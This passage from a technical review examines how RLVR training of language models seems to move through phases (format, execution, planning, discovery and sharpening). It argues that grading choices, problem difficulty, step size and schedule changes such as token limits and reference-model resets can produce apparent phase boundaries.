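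Differences in grading probably also explain part of the apparent loss of ability. Yao and colleagues measured a drop of 15.4 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 on MATH-500 after GRPO. Chen and colleagues, who accepted a correct answer in any box, trained the same model on the same dataset and measured a drop of only 3.2 points, from 96.2% to 93.0%. The two groups' prompts and training settings may also have differed.

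#### The starting model

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without prior supervised fine-tuning, starting from the same pretraining checkpoints. Reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the fine-tuned models, but it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the checkpoints. The suggested reason is that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less to discover. *Ring-Zero* also started without fine-tuning, so its early gain in pass@1024 fits this explanation.

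Fine-tuning can still leave room for reinforcement learning to expand the range of solvable problems. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. Thirty-three problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. The comparison covers only the start and end of the run, so the gains could have come at any time in between.

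#### The meaning of expansion

Differences in definition explain more of the conflict than any of these factors. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives every possible token some probability, so unless a rule excludes unlikely tokens, it would eventually produce the right answer to almost any problem by chance, and training could add almost nothing to the set. Researchers therefore need a cut-off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts the boundary as moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

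Yao and colleagues use a similar cut-off, counting an expansion when the probability of at least one correct action rises above 1/k. But their three-action example doesn't show such an expansion. The common action already earns a reward, so if a reward means a correct answer, the model can solve the problem from the start. Switching later to a better action makes the model more successful or changes its method, but doesn't let it solve a new problem.

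Discovery in *Ring-Zero* and exploration in the theory are therefore different events. A model could first become able to solve many new problems and later replace adequate approaches with better ones. Pass@1024 would then rise early and level off while pass@1 kept rising, as *Ring-Zero* reports. The stronger claim that prolonged training also makes new problems solvable remains in dispute, and none of these studies has shown that happening late in a run on ordinary mathematics.

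### How the divisions fit with format, execution and planning

| Division | Source | What it measures | Can it hold together with format, execution and planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, then planning | Wang and colleagues | Perplexity of routine tokens; variety of strategic phrases | Yes. It supplies the last two phases and counts formatting as execution. |
| Shorter answers, then longer ones | *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* | Response length | Yes, but length doesn't identify a skill. |
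| Single moves, then shortcuts | Abdulsalam and colleagues | Types of step in an invented language | Partly. The later steps are more powerful, but they aren't necessarily plans. |
| Rising stage, then plateau | Deng and colleagues | Accuracy and token entropy | Yes. Format learning falls in the rising stage, but symbols still change in the plateau. |
| Exploitation, then exploration | Yao and colleagues | Probabilities of rewarded actions | Yes, if the rare, better action is a plan. |
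| Discovery, then sharpening | *Ring-Zero* | Pass@1024 and pass@1 | Yes, if later planning improves reliability. No, if it must bring many new problems within reach. |
| Early gains, then growing losses | Chen and colleagues | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | Yes, on the same condition. |

The last two rows limit what a planning phase could be. If better planning late in a run let the model solve problems it previously couldn't, pass@k for large k should rise at that point, unless it was already near its maximum or losses on other problems cancelled the gains. In the runs that come closest to testing this, pass@k for large k levelled off or fell. The late gains that Wang and colleagues attribute to planning would then come mostly from the model choosing workable approaches more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

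Researchers could settle the matter better by tracking strategic phrases and per-problem success rates at the same checkpoints of one run, with a fixed response limit and a lenient grader, than by comparing studies. If new problems became solvable just as strategic phrases grew more varied, that would support a planning phase that adds ability. If the phrases changed but the set of solvable problems stayed the same, planning would be part of sharpening.

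## Why one kind of learning gives way to another

In training with verifiable rewards, a correct answer usually requires a readable format, accurate routine steps and a workable plan, all in the same attempt. Once the model meets one of these requirements nearly every time, improving it further earns almost no extra reward, so training mainly improves the others. This shifting bottleneck could move a run from one phase to the next even when the data and settings stay the same. But a training curve can also flatten and rise again because of which of its existing methods the model uses, the size of the updates or the mix of easy and hard problems.

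### A simple bottleneck model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an attempt earns the reward with probability

P = f × e^m × s

where f is the chance that the format is right, e is the chance of getting one routine step right, m is the number of routine steps, and s is the chance that the plan works. With f = 0.1, e = 0.9, m = 10 and s = 0.3, the attempt succeeds about 1% of the time.

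Suppose also that training adjusts the log-odds of each part, which for the format is log(f / (1 − f)). A small increase δ in these log-odds raises f by f(1 − f)δ, and therefore raises P by P(1 − f)δ. The same calculation for the other parts gives the pull of training on each one:

- format: P(1 − f)
- execution: P × m(1 − e)
- plan: P(1 − s)

Execution has the extra factor m because a more reliable routine step helps m times in each solution. All three pulls contain the factor P, so their relative sizes depend only on their other factors.

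| Point in the run | P | Format, 1 − f | Execution, m(1 − e) | Plan, 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| f has risen to 0.98 | 10.3% | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| e has also risen to 0.99 | 26.6% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the pull on the plan is seven times the pull on execution. The plan's factor, 1 − s, is still 0.7, but P has grown, so the pull on the plan, P(1 − s), is about 25 times what it was at the start. A good plan earns more reward when the model can carry it out and present the answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which leaves the ratios between the pulls unchanged but reduces this growth to about sixfold.

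Learning the format also gives GRPO more groups to learn from. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)^16. If f increases from 0.1 to 0.98 and nothing else changes, that chance rises from 15.5% to 82.3%. Groups in which all 16 attempts succeed are extremely rare at these success rates, so almost every group with a success provides a learning signal.

However, a model can get a reward signal from a problem and still not learn to solve it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed math problems that three small models solved less than 10% of the time before training. For between 17% and 30% of these problems, the success rate stayed below 10% to the end of training, even though the models had found correct answers along the way. Neither guaranteeing one correct attempt in every group of eight nor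 sampling 64 attempts per problem closed the gap with the problems that the models did learn. Many of the correct answers followed incoherent or mistaken reasoning, so rewarding them may have taught the models little that was useful.

### Overlap and order

The pulls at the start are nearly equal, so they don't explain why format would come first. If all three log-odds responded equally to a given pull, s would reach 0.91 by the time f reached 0.90, and the phases would coincide. If the plan's log-odds responded only a twentieth as much, s would be just 0.40 at that point. The usual sequence therefore requires both a bottleneck and a format that is easier to change than planning.

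A plausible reason for that difference is that the same closing tag suits every problem, so nearly every success pushes the model towards it, whereas a plan suits only some problems. Chen, He and Zhao provide indirect support, having found that correct attempts at easy problems pushed the model's parameters in similar directions, while those at the unlearnable problems pushed in directions unlike any others. A separate format reward also favours learning the format, and with the same weight as the accuracy reward, it would make the initial push towards the correct format more than ten times as strong.

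The model also predicts that phases overlap, because no pull reaches zero until its part is perfect, and that their order depends on the starting point. A run that starts with f = 0.98 has almost no formatting phase. One that starts with e = 0.995 has an execution pull of only 0.05 on ten-step problems, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that some stronger models largely skip the execution phase. Longer solutions increase the execution pull, from 0.1 at ten steps to 0.5 at fifty when e = 0.99, so execution can become a bottleneck again.

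The best direct evidence for the e^m term comes from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, which trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, one of them based on the Rubik's Cube, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success fell roughly geometrically with chain length, and the product of the step success rates had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.96 with success on the whole chain. Of the chains that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those chains.

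Gradual progress on single steps can look sudden on multi-step problems because the steps' success rates multiply. If the success rate of each step rises from 30% to 70%, success on a five-step chain rises from 0.2% to 17%. Someone who tested only the chains could conclude that the model had gained a new ability, when it had only become better at steps it already knew.

A model that performs each step reliably can still fail to combine them. Yuan and colleagues' model reached 90% accuracy on single string functions, which should give about 73% on three in a row (0.9³), but its accuracy there was near zero. Combining steps therefore needs a separate factor, which the bottleneck model includes in s.

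The model treats the parts as independent, although a better plan may need fewer routine steps, which would lower m. It reduces planning to a single number, although a language model may plan well in algebra and badly in geometry. It also makes the simplifying assumptions that only sound solutions earn the reward and that improving one part never damages another.

### Choosing among existing methods

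Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the fast and slow stages to changes in the model's choice of reasoning pattern. In their theory, the model first picks a pattern, such as checking every step or checking only at the end, and then produces an answer. Each pattern has a fixed success rate, and RLVR changes only how often the model picks it.

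The assumption of fixed success rates comes from experiments with number puzzles, long arithmetic expressions and hard math problems. The experiments sorted solutions into patterns and compared how often models used each one before and after RLVR. A pattern's success rate was measured by giving the model the beginning of a solution that followed the pattern and letting the model finish it. The trained models favoured the more successful patterns. The success rate within a pattern sometimes barely changed, most clearly on the puzzles.

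As in the exploitation-exploration theory, the push that training gives a pattern is the pattern's probability times the difference between its success rate and the model's average accuracy. The table applies this rule to three patterns with invented success rates, from two starting points.

| Pattern | Success rate | Quick case: probability, push | Slow case: probability, push |
|---|---|---|---|
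| Best | 90% | 60%, +0.102 | 5%, +0.021 |
| Second best | 60% | 30%, −0.039 | 70%, +0.077 |
| Poor | 10% | 10%, −0.063 | 25%, −0.098 |
| **Average accuracy** | | **73%** | **49%** |

In the quick case, average accuracy is higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best, so training reinforces only the best pattern. Chen, Li and Zou prove that the time needed to reduce the combined probability of the other patterns to ε then grows no faster than 1/ε.

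In the slow case, the second-best pattern's success rate is also above the model's average accuracy. Training reinforces this pattern almost four times as strongly as the best one, because the model uses it much more often. The best pattern's probability even falls slightly at first. Chen, Li and Zou call this the entanglement stage, and it lasts until average accuracy exceeds the second-best pattern's success rate.

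The paper's upper limit on the length of this stage depends on γ, which is the combined starting probability of all patterns except the second best, divided by the starting probability of the best. The slow case has the same probabilities as an example in the paper, where γ = (0.25 + 0.05) / 0.05 = 6. The limit grows roughly as γ raised to a multiple of itself, which increases quickly (2² is 4 and 6⁶ is 46,656). An upper limit doesn't prove that the stage lasts that long.

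With these figures, accuracy would climb towards 60% as the second-best pattern replaced the poor one, slow down, and then climb towards 90%. Judged by accuracy alone, this might look like an execution phase followed by a planning phase, even though training was changing which method the model used the whole time.

Chen, Li and Zou fine-tuned models on different mixtures of patterns before RLVR on long arithmetic. Training led quickly to the best pattern with one mixture, but progress was slow at first with another. Fine-tuning on examples of the best pattern can therefore shorten or remove the slow stage. A plateau that appears in one model and not in another may reflect only a difference in their fine-tuning data.

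The assumption of fixed success rates is probably too strong for many runs. Chen, Li and Zou had already taught their models the answer format, and their puzzles used only addition and subtraction, so format and execution may have had little room to improve. In that case, the bottleneck model would also predict that training mostly changes the choice of method. But in Zhou and Li's Countdown run, nearly two thirds of the later gain came from finishing more reliably after the first operation.

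### Step size and the shape of the curve

An accuracy curve can bend even while one skill improves at a steady rate. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, analyse how much each update changes the log-odds of a correct answer. They start with the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the model's correct attempts more likely, and subtract the same average for its incorrect attempts. They call the difference the gradient gap. For small updates to a single problem,

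change in log-odds of success ≈ alignment × step size

where alignment measures how far the gradient gap points in the direction of the update.

If this product is 0.05 at every update, accuracy takes 48 updates to rise from 1% to 10%, 88 to rise from 10% to 90%, and another 48 to reach 99%. The curve rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens, although the learning process never changes.

Real algorithms make the slow start even slower, because updates scale with the standard deviation of the rewards under GRPO and with its square under Dr. GRPO. If the gradient gap and answer length stay the same, the effective step for a problem the model solves 1% of the time is about 5 times smaller under GRPO, and about 25 times smaller under Dr. GRPO, than for one it solves half the time.

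Steps can also be too large. Suk and Duan prove that accuracy converges towards 100% if the steps are small enough and stay aligned with the gradient gap. They also construct cases in which larger steps lower accuracy at every update until it reaches zero, even though each update points in a helpful direction. Wrong answers tend to be more varied than right ones, so a large step can sharply raise the probability of some of them.

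According to Suk and Duan's analysis, the safe step size shrinks as answers get longer and as accuracy approaches 100%. GRPO compensates for longer answers by dividing by answer length, but it doesn't adjust enough for accuracy. As accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the safe step size shrinks tenfold, while GRPO's shrinks only about threefold. They suggest that this may be why some runs stall below 100%. If so, a run can plateau because its steps are too large, even though the model could still learn more from the problems.

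When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on three math datasets, its accuracy rose with accumulated alignment much as the theory predicts. This supports the account of the curve's shape, but it doesn't show that oversized steps caused any particular plateau.

### Problem difficulty as a cause of plateaus

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), Huang, Wen and colleagues show that gaps in difficulty can determine whether a run improves steadily or stalls and then improves suddenly.

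They analyse a one-layer transformer that has to apply L operations in the right order. The model can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly, so it only has to learn which one comes next. The reward depends on the final result alone. The training signal from a problem is then proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is close to the model's chance of getting one step right. (More exactly, it is the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one.) This has the same form as the execution pull in the bottleneck model when format and plan are perfect, divided by the number of steps.

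| Δ | 5-step problem | 15-step problem | 45-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

Long problems provide almost no signal until the model performs each step reliably, and by then the signal from short problems is fading. Problems of intermediate length fill this gap. Without them, the model has to become very reliable by training on problems it already solves nearly every time, and when its accuracy is near 100%, each tenfold cut in its error rate takes about ten times as long as the last. In the transformer, Δ is also lower on longer problems because attention spreads over more operations, so the gap is wider than in the table.

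Huang and colleagues prove results for a mix of lengths in which each is R times the previous one. They count a length as visible when the model succeeds 1% of the time and as mastered at 99%. If R is a moderate constant, learning passes from one length to the next in a "relay". If R grows without limit as the task gets larger, a much longer plateau separates mastery of one length from visible success on the next. The relay shortens the plateau by a factor of roughly d^(C²/(C + R)) or more, where d is the number of possible states and C is a constant set by the pretrained part of the model. This benefit shrinks as R increases. For either kind of R, the model masters a length quickly once success becomes visible, so plotting each length separately can produce a staircase pattern even in the relay case.

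In a small-scale experiment that mixed 5-, 15- and 45-step problems, the model improved on the shorter problems first and then on the longer ones. When the mix contained only 5- and 35-step problems, reward on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout.

Huang and colleagues also trained language models to multiply whole numbers, using GRPO for 1,000 updates. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, but stayed at 0% when trained only on five-digit numbers. They then trained on a mix of lengths.

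| Model | Digits in the mix with small gaps | Digits in the mix with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With small gaps between lengths, accuracy on each harder length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous one had grown. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero. The comparison is cleaner for the smaller model because both of its mixes end at nine digits. The larger model's mixes end at 10 and 18 digits, so difficulty could explain some of the contrast. Long multiplication takes 100 single-digit products for 10-digit numbers and 324 for 18-digit numbers.

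When accuracy at a given length stays at zero, the results show the plateau but not the predicted jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such a jump on synthetic programming problems that the starting models had failed in every one of many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the plateau and the jump both come from the model steadily getting better at choosing the next operation. This improvement becomes visible when the model can solve longer problems. A late jump in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a change from execution to planning unless accuracy also jumps among problems of similar difficulty. If the training set has many levels of difficulty, the separate jumps could average out to a smooth curve.

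Problems differ only in length in this theory, and Huang and colleagues note that the theory doesn't cover planning or search. Factors other than length also affect difficulty. Park and colleagues found that some Countdown solutions are harder to learn than others with the same depth of nested calculations. The hardest tend to require the model to look ahead before it starts a complex part of the calculation.

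#### Competition between problems

Learning one kind of problem can also hold back another. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a minimal learner that chooses between two actions in two situations. Each situation has a different right action, and the two share a parameter. If the success rates are J₁ and J₂, and a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂), the rates change at speeds

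2a² − ab for J₁, and 2b² − ab for J₂.

When the learner succeeds 50% of the time in one situation and 10% of the time in another, the first success rate rises at a speed of 0.10 while the second falls at 0.006. The learner therefore gets worse in the weaker situation while it masters the stronger one. It then improves very slowly in the weaker situation because it rarely takes the rewarded action there. With eight situations, Schaul and colleagues saw a series of plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. The problem largely disappeared when the situations shared no parameters, or when the learner trained on the right answers instead of its own attempts.

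The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also sharpen the boundary. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues used supervised learning to train a small network on two unrelated tasks, one with ten times the weight of the other. The network began to improve rapidly on the lower-weighted task only when it had finished learning the other. They attribute this to optimizers that mainly follow the sign of each parameter's gradient, because the task with the larger gradient determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. Adam, a common choice for language models, behaves partly this way. A sharp boundary therefore doesn't prove that the later skill depends on the earlier one.

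Measurements inside the model might help distinguish these causes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning moves between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. It also predicts that the local learning coefficient, a measure of the complexity of what the model has learned, rises during each drop. If a language model's accuracy jumped while this measure stayed level, the jump would more likely come from gradual improvement on problems of mixed difficulty than from an internal transition.

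## Phase boundaries produced by the training schedule

Engineers often change settings partway through a run. They may let the model write longer answers, switch to harder problems or lower the learning rate. Any of these changes can put a bend in a training curve that looks like the start of a new phase.

To find out whether a change in a training setting caused a phase boundary, researchers can repeat the run with the setting fixed and see whether the boundary still appears. They can also make the change earlier or later and see whether the boundary moves with it. To use less compute, they can continue two copies of the model from a checkpoint saved just before the change and apply the new setting to only one. Researchers have tested few of the reported phases in any of these ways.

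### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the word "wait"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both accuracy and response length at that step to the change. The same paper describes the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which may be true of the earlier growth but can't be true of the jump it attributes to the higher limit.

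The "aha moment", when the model's use of "wait" suddenly increased, came at nearly the same time. In the published example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then squares both sides, as it did at the start. The printed part therefore shows the model rechecking its work but not finding a new method.

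The paper's supplement gives the approximate time when the word "wait" spread. DeepSeek states that the whole run covered the training set 1.6 times, which implies when the second pass through the problems took place.

| Step | Use of "wait" | Change in training |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | nearly absent | |
| 4,000–7,000 | occasional | second pass through the problems begins around step 6,500 |
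| After 8,000 | large spikes | response limit doubles at step 8,200 |

The spikes and the new limit are so close together that the limit is an obvious possible cause. It can't have introduced the word, which the model had been using occasionally for thousands of steps. If the spikes began right at step 8,000, they came slightly before the change, but the timings are too approximate to show which came first.

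A broader count gives better evidence of gradual learning. Three experts chose ten reflective words, including "however", "verify" and "mistake", and the total count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. Some of that rise may be due to longer answers.

A higher token limit can raise measured accuracy without any learning. If 20% of attempts run out of tokens and half of those would have reached the right answer, accuracy rises by 10 points once they can finish. This may not explain R1-Zero's jump, because DeepSeek's general test settings cap answers at 32,768 tokens. If that cap also applied to the training curve, the jump must have come from a change in the model.

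Raising the token limit can also change which methods training favours. Suppose a careful method is right 80% of the time when it finishes, but a quarter of its attempts run out of tokens. It is then rewarded only 60% of the time, so training favours a shorter method that succeeds 65% of the time. Once the limit is high enough for every attempt to finish, the careful method is rewarded 80% of the time, and training starts to favour it. The model would then be learning to plan differently, but the timing of the shift would depend on when the engineers raised the limit.

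Continuing the run from step 8,000 with the old limit would test this. Four hundred steps would probably show whether "wait" still spreads, with about 4% as many updates as the full run. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with similar settings and a single limit of 32,768 tokens. Counting "wait" in the outputs of its checkpoints would be a partial check.

### Ring-Zero's schedule

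The trillion-parameter run in *Ring-Zero* had more scheduled changes. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the response limit started at 4K tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64K. Every 400 steps, the engineers replaced the reference model, from which the penalty term measures drift, with the latest checkpoint. After step 2,800, they switched to harder problems. The table shows what this schedule implies if they followed it exactly.

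| Step | Response limit | Problems | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4K | initial set | original |
| 800 | doubles to 8K | | replaced |
| 1,600 | doubles to 16K | | replaced |
| 2,400 | doubles to 32K | | replaced |
| 2,800 | | harder set | replaced |
| 3,200 | doubles to 64K | | replaced |

Every doubling and the switch to harder problems coincided with a new reference model, so a bend in the curves at any of these steps would have at least two possible causes. At steps 400, 1,200 and 2,000, only the reference model changed. If replacing it bends the curves, they should also bend at those steps.

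*Ring-Zero* reports that reward and length rose steadily through the first 2,800 steps, so the first three doublings of the length limit don't seem to have caused a jump like R1-Zero's. Raising the limit has little effect unless many answers are already close to it. The report divides the run into discovery and sharpening, but it doesn't compare the run with one that had a fixed limit.

The engineers tested several settings separately on their smaller, 104-billion-parameter model. Answers grew longer when every token had equal weight, but not when every answer had equal weight. Doubling the length limit nearly doubled the length of the answers. The table shows the other comparisons.

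| Comparison | Response length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loose or strict rule for ending an answer | grew rapidly with the loose rule | stagnated with the loose rule |
| Learning rate of 1, 2 or 3 millionths | similar | similar |
| With or without the penalty for drift | not the focus of the comparison | crashed without the penalty |

Under the loose rule, the model added endless garbled text after its answer. Answers also grew longer on easy questions that the model already solved. *Ring-Zero* calls this "length inertia" and attributes it to the token-level loss, which weights every token equally. Much of the growth in length thus seems to come from the choice of loss and limit.

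After the first round, the engineers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on shortened versions of the trained model's answers. They then resumed reinforcement learning without the penalty for drift and with a sample-level loss, which weights every answer equally. Over the whole pipeline, answer length would therefore grow for a long period, then become stable exactly when the engineers changed the method.

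### Response limits in other runs

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares a run that used a length limit of 16K tokens from the start with one that began at 8K and switched to 16K later. In the second run, response length and AIME 2024 accuracy began to rise immediately after the switch, so the schedule determined the timing of the upturn. Accuracy caught up with the first run within about 500 steps.

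*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports the same pattern after several extensions of the limit, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned to reason by imitation. An 8K limit initially lowered the model's accuracy, which recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 steps as the model learned to write more compactly. When the limit rose to 16K, average length increased from 4K to about 6.5K tokens within 500 steps and AIME 2024 accuracy from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. Further extensions to 24K and 32K had similar effects. Because length and accuracy increase together, someone who didn't know when the limit changed could mistake each of these bursts for the start of a planning phase.

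A longer limit doesn't always help, however. *FastCuRL* (2025) compared limits of 8K, 16K and 24K in a late stage of training and got the best results with 16K. It attributes this to a short limit in the first stage, which had already restrained the length of the model's answers.

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an even more lasting effect when they trained models to write code. A small initial limit reduced the length and variety of answers, and the longer it stayed in place, the less the model recovered when they raised it. This seems to conflict with the quick recovery in the Skywork experiment, but the tasks and starting models differed, and a model that already writes long solutions may return to them more easily.

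A token limit can shape a training curve even if it never changes. Some engineers exclude attempts that run out of tokens from the update, so that the model isn't penalised for them. When Li and colleagues did this, accuracy rose quickly, declined and then settled. In the *Tina* runs, format reward and length turned at the same time, which also needs testing with a different limit.

### The limit in the study of execution and planning

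Wang and colleagues, who reported the shift from execution to planning, raised the response limit from 16K to 32K tokens when more than 20% of answers reached the limit. They applied this rule in all their experiments but don't say at which steps the limit changed. Models whose answers stayed short would have kept the 16K limit throughout.

The rule makes cause and effect hard to separate, because growing answers trigger the switch, which then allows them to grow further. Accuracy may also rise after the switch, because at most 80% of training attempts could have earned a reward just before it.

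The measures of planning have the same problem. As described earlier, checks near the end of a solution can raise semantic entropy, and a higher limit lets more of these checks appear even if the model's tendency to produce them has not changed.

The early drop in the perplexity of execution tokens and the first part of the rise in semantic entropy on the Qwen models are much less likely to come from the rule, because both happened at the start of training. The later upturn on Llama is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues also filtered the training questions for Llama-3.1-Instruct during the run, which changes the mix of problems as the model improves.

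A run with a 32K limit from the start would resolve much of this uncertainty. If strategic phrases still became more varied after execution levelled off, raising the limit couldn't be the reason.

### Changes in the training problems

Switching to harder problems can raise average response length even if the model answers each problem as before. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens on an easy problem and 5,000 on a hard one. If the share of hard problems rises from 20% to 60%, average length rises from 1,800 to 3,400 tokens. Accuracy on the training problems would fall at the same time. Testing every checkpoint on the same set of problems removes this effect.

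The training problems can also change what the model learns. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two runs with the same model and algorithm. Answers became much shorter when the training set contained only ViRL39K, a collection of problems with images, but grew longer when it also included a set of math problems. Li and colleagues saw answers grow faster on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one. Researchers could test whether a data switch caused a boundary by moving the switch by a few hundred steps or by keeping the original problems in one copy of the run.

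Overall accuracy can mislead even without a switch in the training schedule, as R1-Zero's results on the MATH benchmark show. The model quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, it improved from about 55% to 90% over the run. Late gains therefore came mostly from harder problems, regardless of which skills the model was improving.

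### How the update weights each attempt

The update formula can produce a hump or plateau in a training curve even if engineers never change it. Park and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, with and without dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Reward rose at the same pace either way for the first 25 steps. After that, the models trained with the division gave much longer answers and their reward stalled.

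They also trained one model only on positive advantages and another only on negative ones, keeping the division in both. Training on negative advantages reproduced the long answers and the stall, while training on positive ones gave curves like those without the division. The early growth in length therefore came from the penalties for below-average attempts. Someone who saw only the original curves might have mistaken this growth for a period of exploration.

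Several projects may also share the length bias described earlier. Liu and colleagues found that the open-source PPO implementations they examined, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, divide the loss by response length, as the original form of GRPO does. If answers grow longer during training in several such projects, that is therefore not independent evidence of a planning phase. Training the same model with and without this division, as *Ring-Zero* did, would test whether the bias explains the growth.

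### Reference models and learning rates

A penalty for drifting from a reference model can hold back learning until engineers replace the reference. For example, a model might choose between two methods, one that always earns a reward of 1 and one that always earns 0. If the penalty has weight β, training stops raising the log-odds of the better method once they are 1/β above their value in the reference model.

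With β = 0.5, a method that starts at 1% levels off at about 7%. If engineers then make the current model the reference, it can rise to 36%, and replacing the reference again can raise it to 80%. The curve would look like a staircase, even though the reward and the problems never changed.

The actual penalty weights were much smaller. R1-Zero used 0.001 and also replaced its reference model every 400 steps, and the first round in *Ring-Zero* used 0.0001. With weights this small, the ceiling in this simple model would be too high to matter. The crash without the penalty shows that even a weak penalty can affect a real run, so it's still worth changing when the reference model is replaced to see whether any bends move too.

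A shrinking learning rate can produce a plateau because each update changes the model less. This may be why Du and colleagues' 600-step run levelled off. They reported further gains after resuming the run for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, although the extra steps may have mattered as much as the rate.

### Runs with fixed settings

Engineers often intervene because a run has stalled, and any recovery can then look like a new phase. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that monitors and adjusts training. In one run with Qwen3-4B, the agents left the settings alone for 100 steps and then made a series of changes. Accuracy peaked at 29.74% during the plateau before the changes and reached 41.58% at step 180. Measuring how much the changes contributed would require continuing a copy of the run from step 100 with the old settings.

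*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest comparison without such changes. It lists nine earlier projects that trained small models on mathematics, eight of which split training into stages and four of which reset the reference model. He, Qu and colleagues then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one for 4,380 steps and the other for 3,440. Both runs used one set of problems, a constant learning rate, a fixed limit of about 16K tokens and no reference model.

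Average accuracy on nine math benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% for the first model and from 56.7% to 64.3% for the second. He et al. describe the improvement as smooth, with no extended plateaus. This is evidence against the idea that accuracy must rise in visible stages during long runs. It reveals little about the order in which skills develop, because both models had already learned to reason from larger models' solutions, and average accuracy can rise smoothly even when skills improve one after another.

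The first model's answers shrank from 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, then stayed in that range. No schedule change caused the boundary between these two stretches, but the fixed token limit may have, since attempts that ran out of tokens received no reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports shrinking answers, in runs with Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, and suggests that shorter answers may help a model finish within its limit.

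A constant reward setting can also produce a late plateau. When He and colleagues added a penalty for very long answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. When they also used a more lenient checker, it levelled off at 45%. Both runs diverged from the original only after about 2,000 steps. Keeping a setting fixed during a run rules out a change in that setting as the cause of a boundary, but researchers have to compare runs with different settings to rule out the setting itself as the cause.

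### Which reported phases have passed a check

The shift from single moves to shortcuts in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* is the most likely to have come from learning, because it appeared under fixed settings. The tight response limit may still have determined when shortcuts became useful. In most runs, the early format jump probably doesn't come from a schedule change either, because it's often over before engineers make one.

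| Reported boundary | Change during the run | Result of any check |
|---|---|---|
| Single moves to shortcuts | none in reward, problems or limit | appeared with these settings fixed; nobody has varied the limit |
| Execution to planning | possible rise in limit from 16K to 32K | no comparison with a fixed limit |
| Rising stage to plateau in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* | none reported | in Jin and colleagues' separate experiment, a reward for uncertainty let accuracy keep rising |
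| Discovery to sharpening | several changes in limit, problems and reference model | no comparison with a fixed schedule |
| R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 | limit doubled | DeepSeek attributes it to the new limit; no control run |
| Upturn in the Skywork run | limit raised from 8K | followed the switch; accuracy matched a run with 16K throughout |

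## How regularly the phases appear across models and inside them

Wang and colleagues report a consistent shift from execution to planning across eight models, but their appendix describes exceptions in five of them. Four began to vary their strategic phrases almost immediately, and one never varied them, so at most three of the eight can show both phases in order.

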